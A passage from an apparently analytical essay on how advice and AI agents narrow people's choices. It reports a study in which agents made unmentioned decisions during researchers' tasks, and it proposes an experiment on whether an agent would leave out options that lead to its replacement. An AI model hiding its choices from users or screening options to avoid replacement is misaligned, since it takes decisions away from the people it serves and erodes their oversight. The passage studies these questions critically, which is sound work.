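Ji points to something that counting options would miss, but the argument is difficult to test. If the illusion can occur with many options and no feeling of pressure, we need another way to tell a student who was steered from one who followed good advice. One could give similar students differently framed advice about the same degrees and see whether their choices change. That would measure the influence of the framing, but it wouldn't show which students had made the decision their own.

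### Assistants that decide without asking

AI agents that carry out long tasks also limit people's choices by making decisions their users never see. *Atlas* (2026) reports on 12 researchers who used such agents in their work. All of them had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. One described "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one without mentioning it, even though the choice was a matter of taste. Another checked that the agent had followed the agreed plan and only later found a mistake in how it had carried out the plan.

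These omissions took decisions away from the researchers, but they aren't evidence that the agents were protecting themselves. An agent that stopped to ask about every small decision would be useless, so agents have an ordinary reason to make most of them alone. None of the studies in this section establishes that a deployed AI has screened people's options to keep control, and most weren't designed to look for it.

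Telling people about the options may not be enough either. When the agent did present one researcher with a set of options and its reasons, the researcher reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. That might mean the agent steered the researcher, or just that its advice was usually good. An experimenter could find out by sometimes putting a different option first, with equally persuasive reasons. To look for screening, the experimenter could keep the task the same, vary whether one option would lead to the agent's replacement, and check whether the agent left that option out more often when it would.
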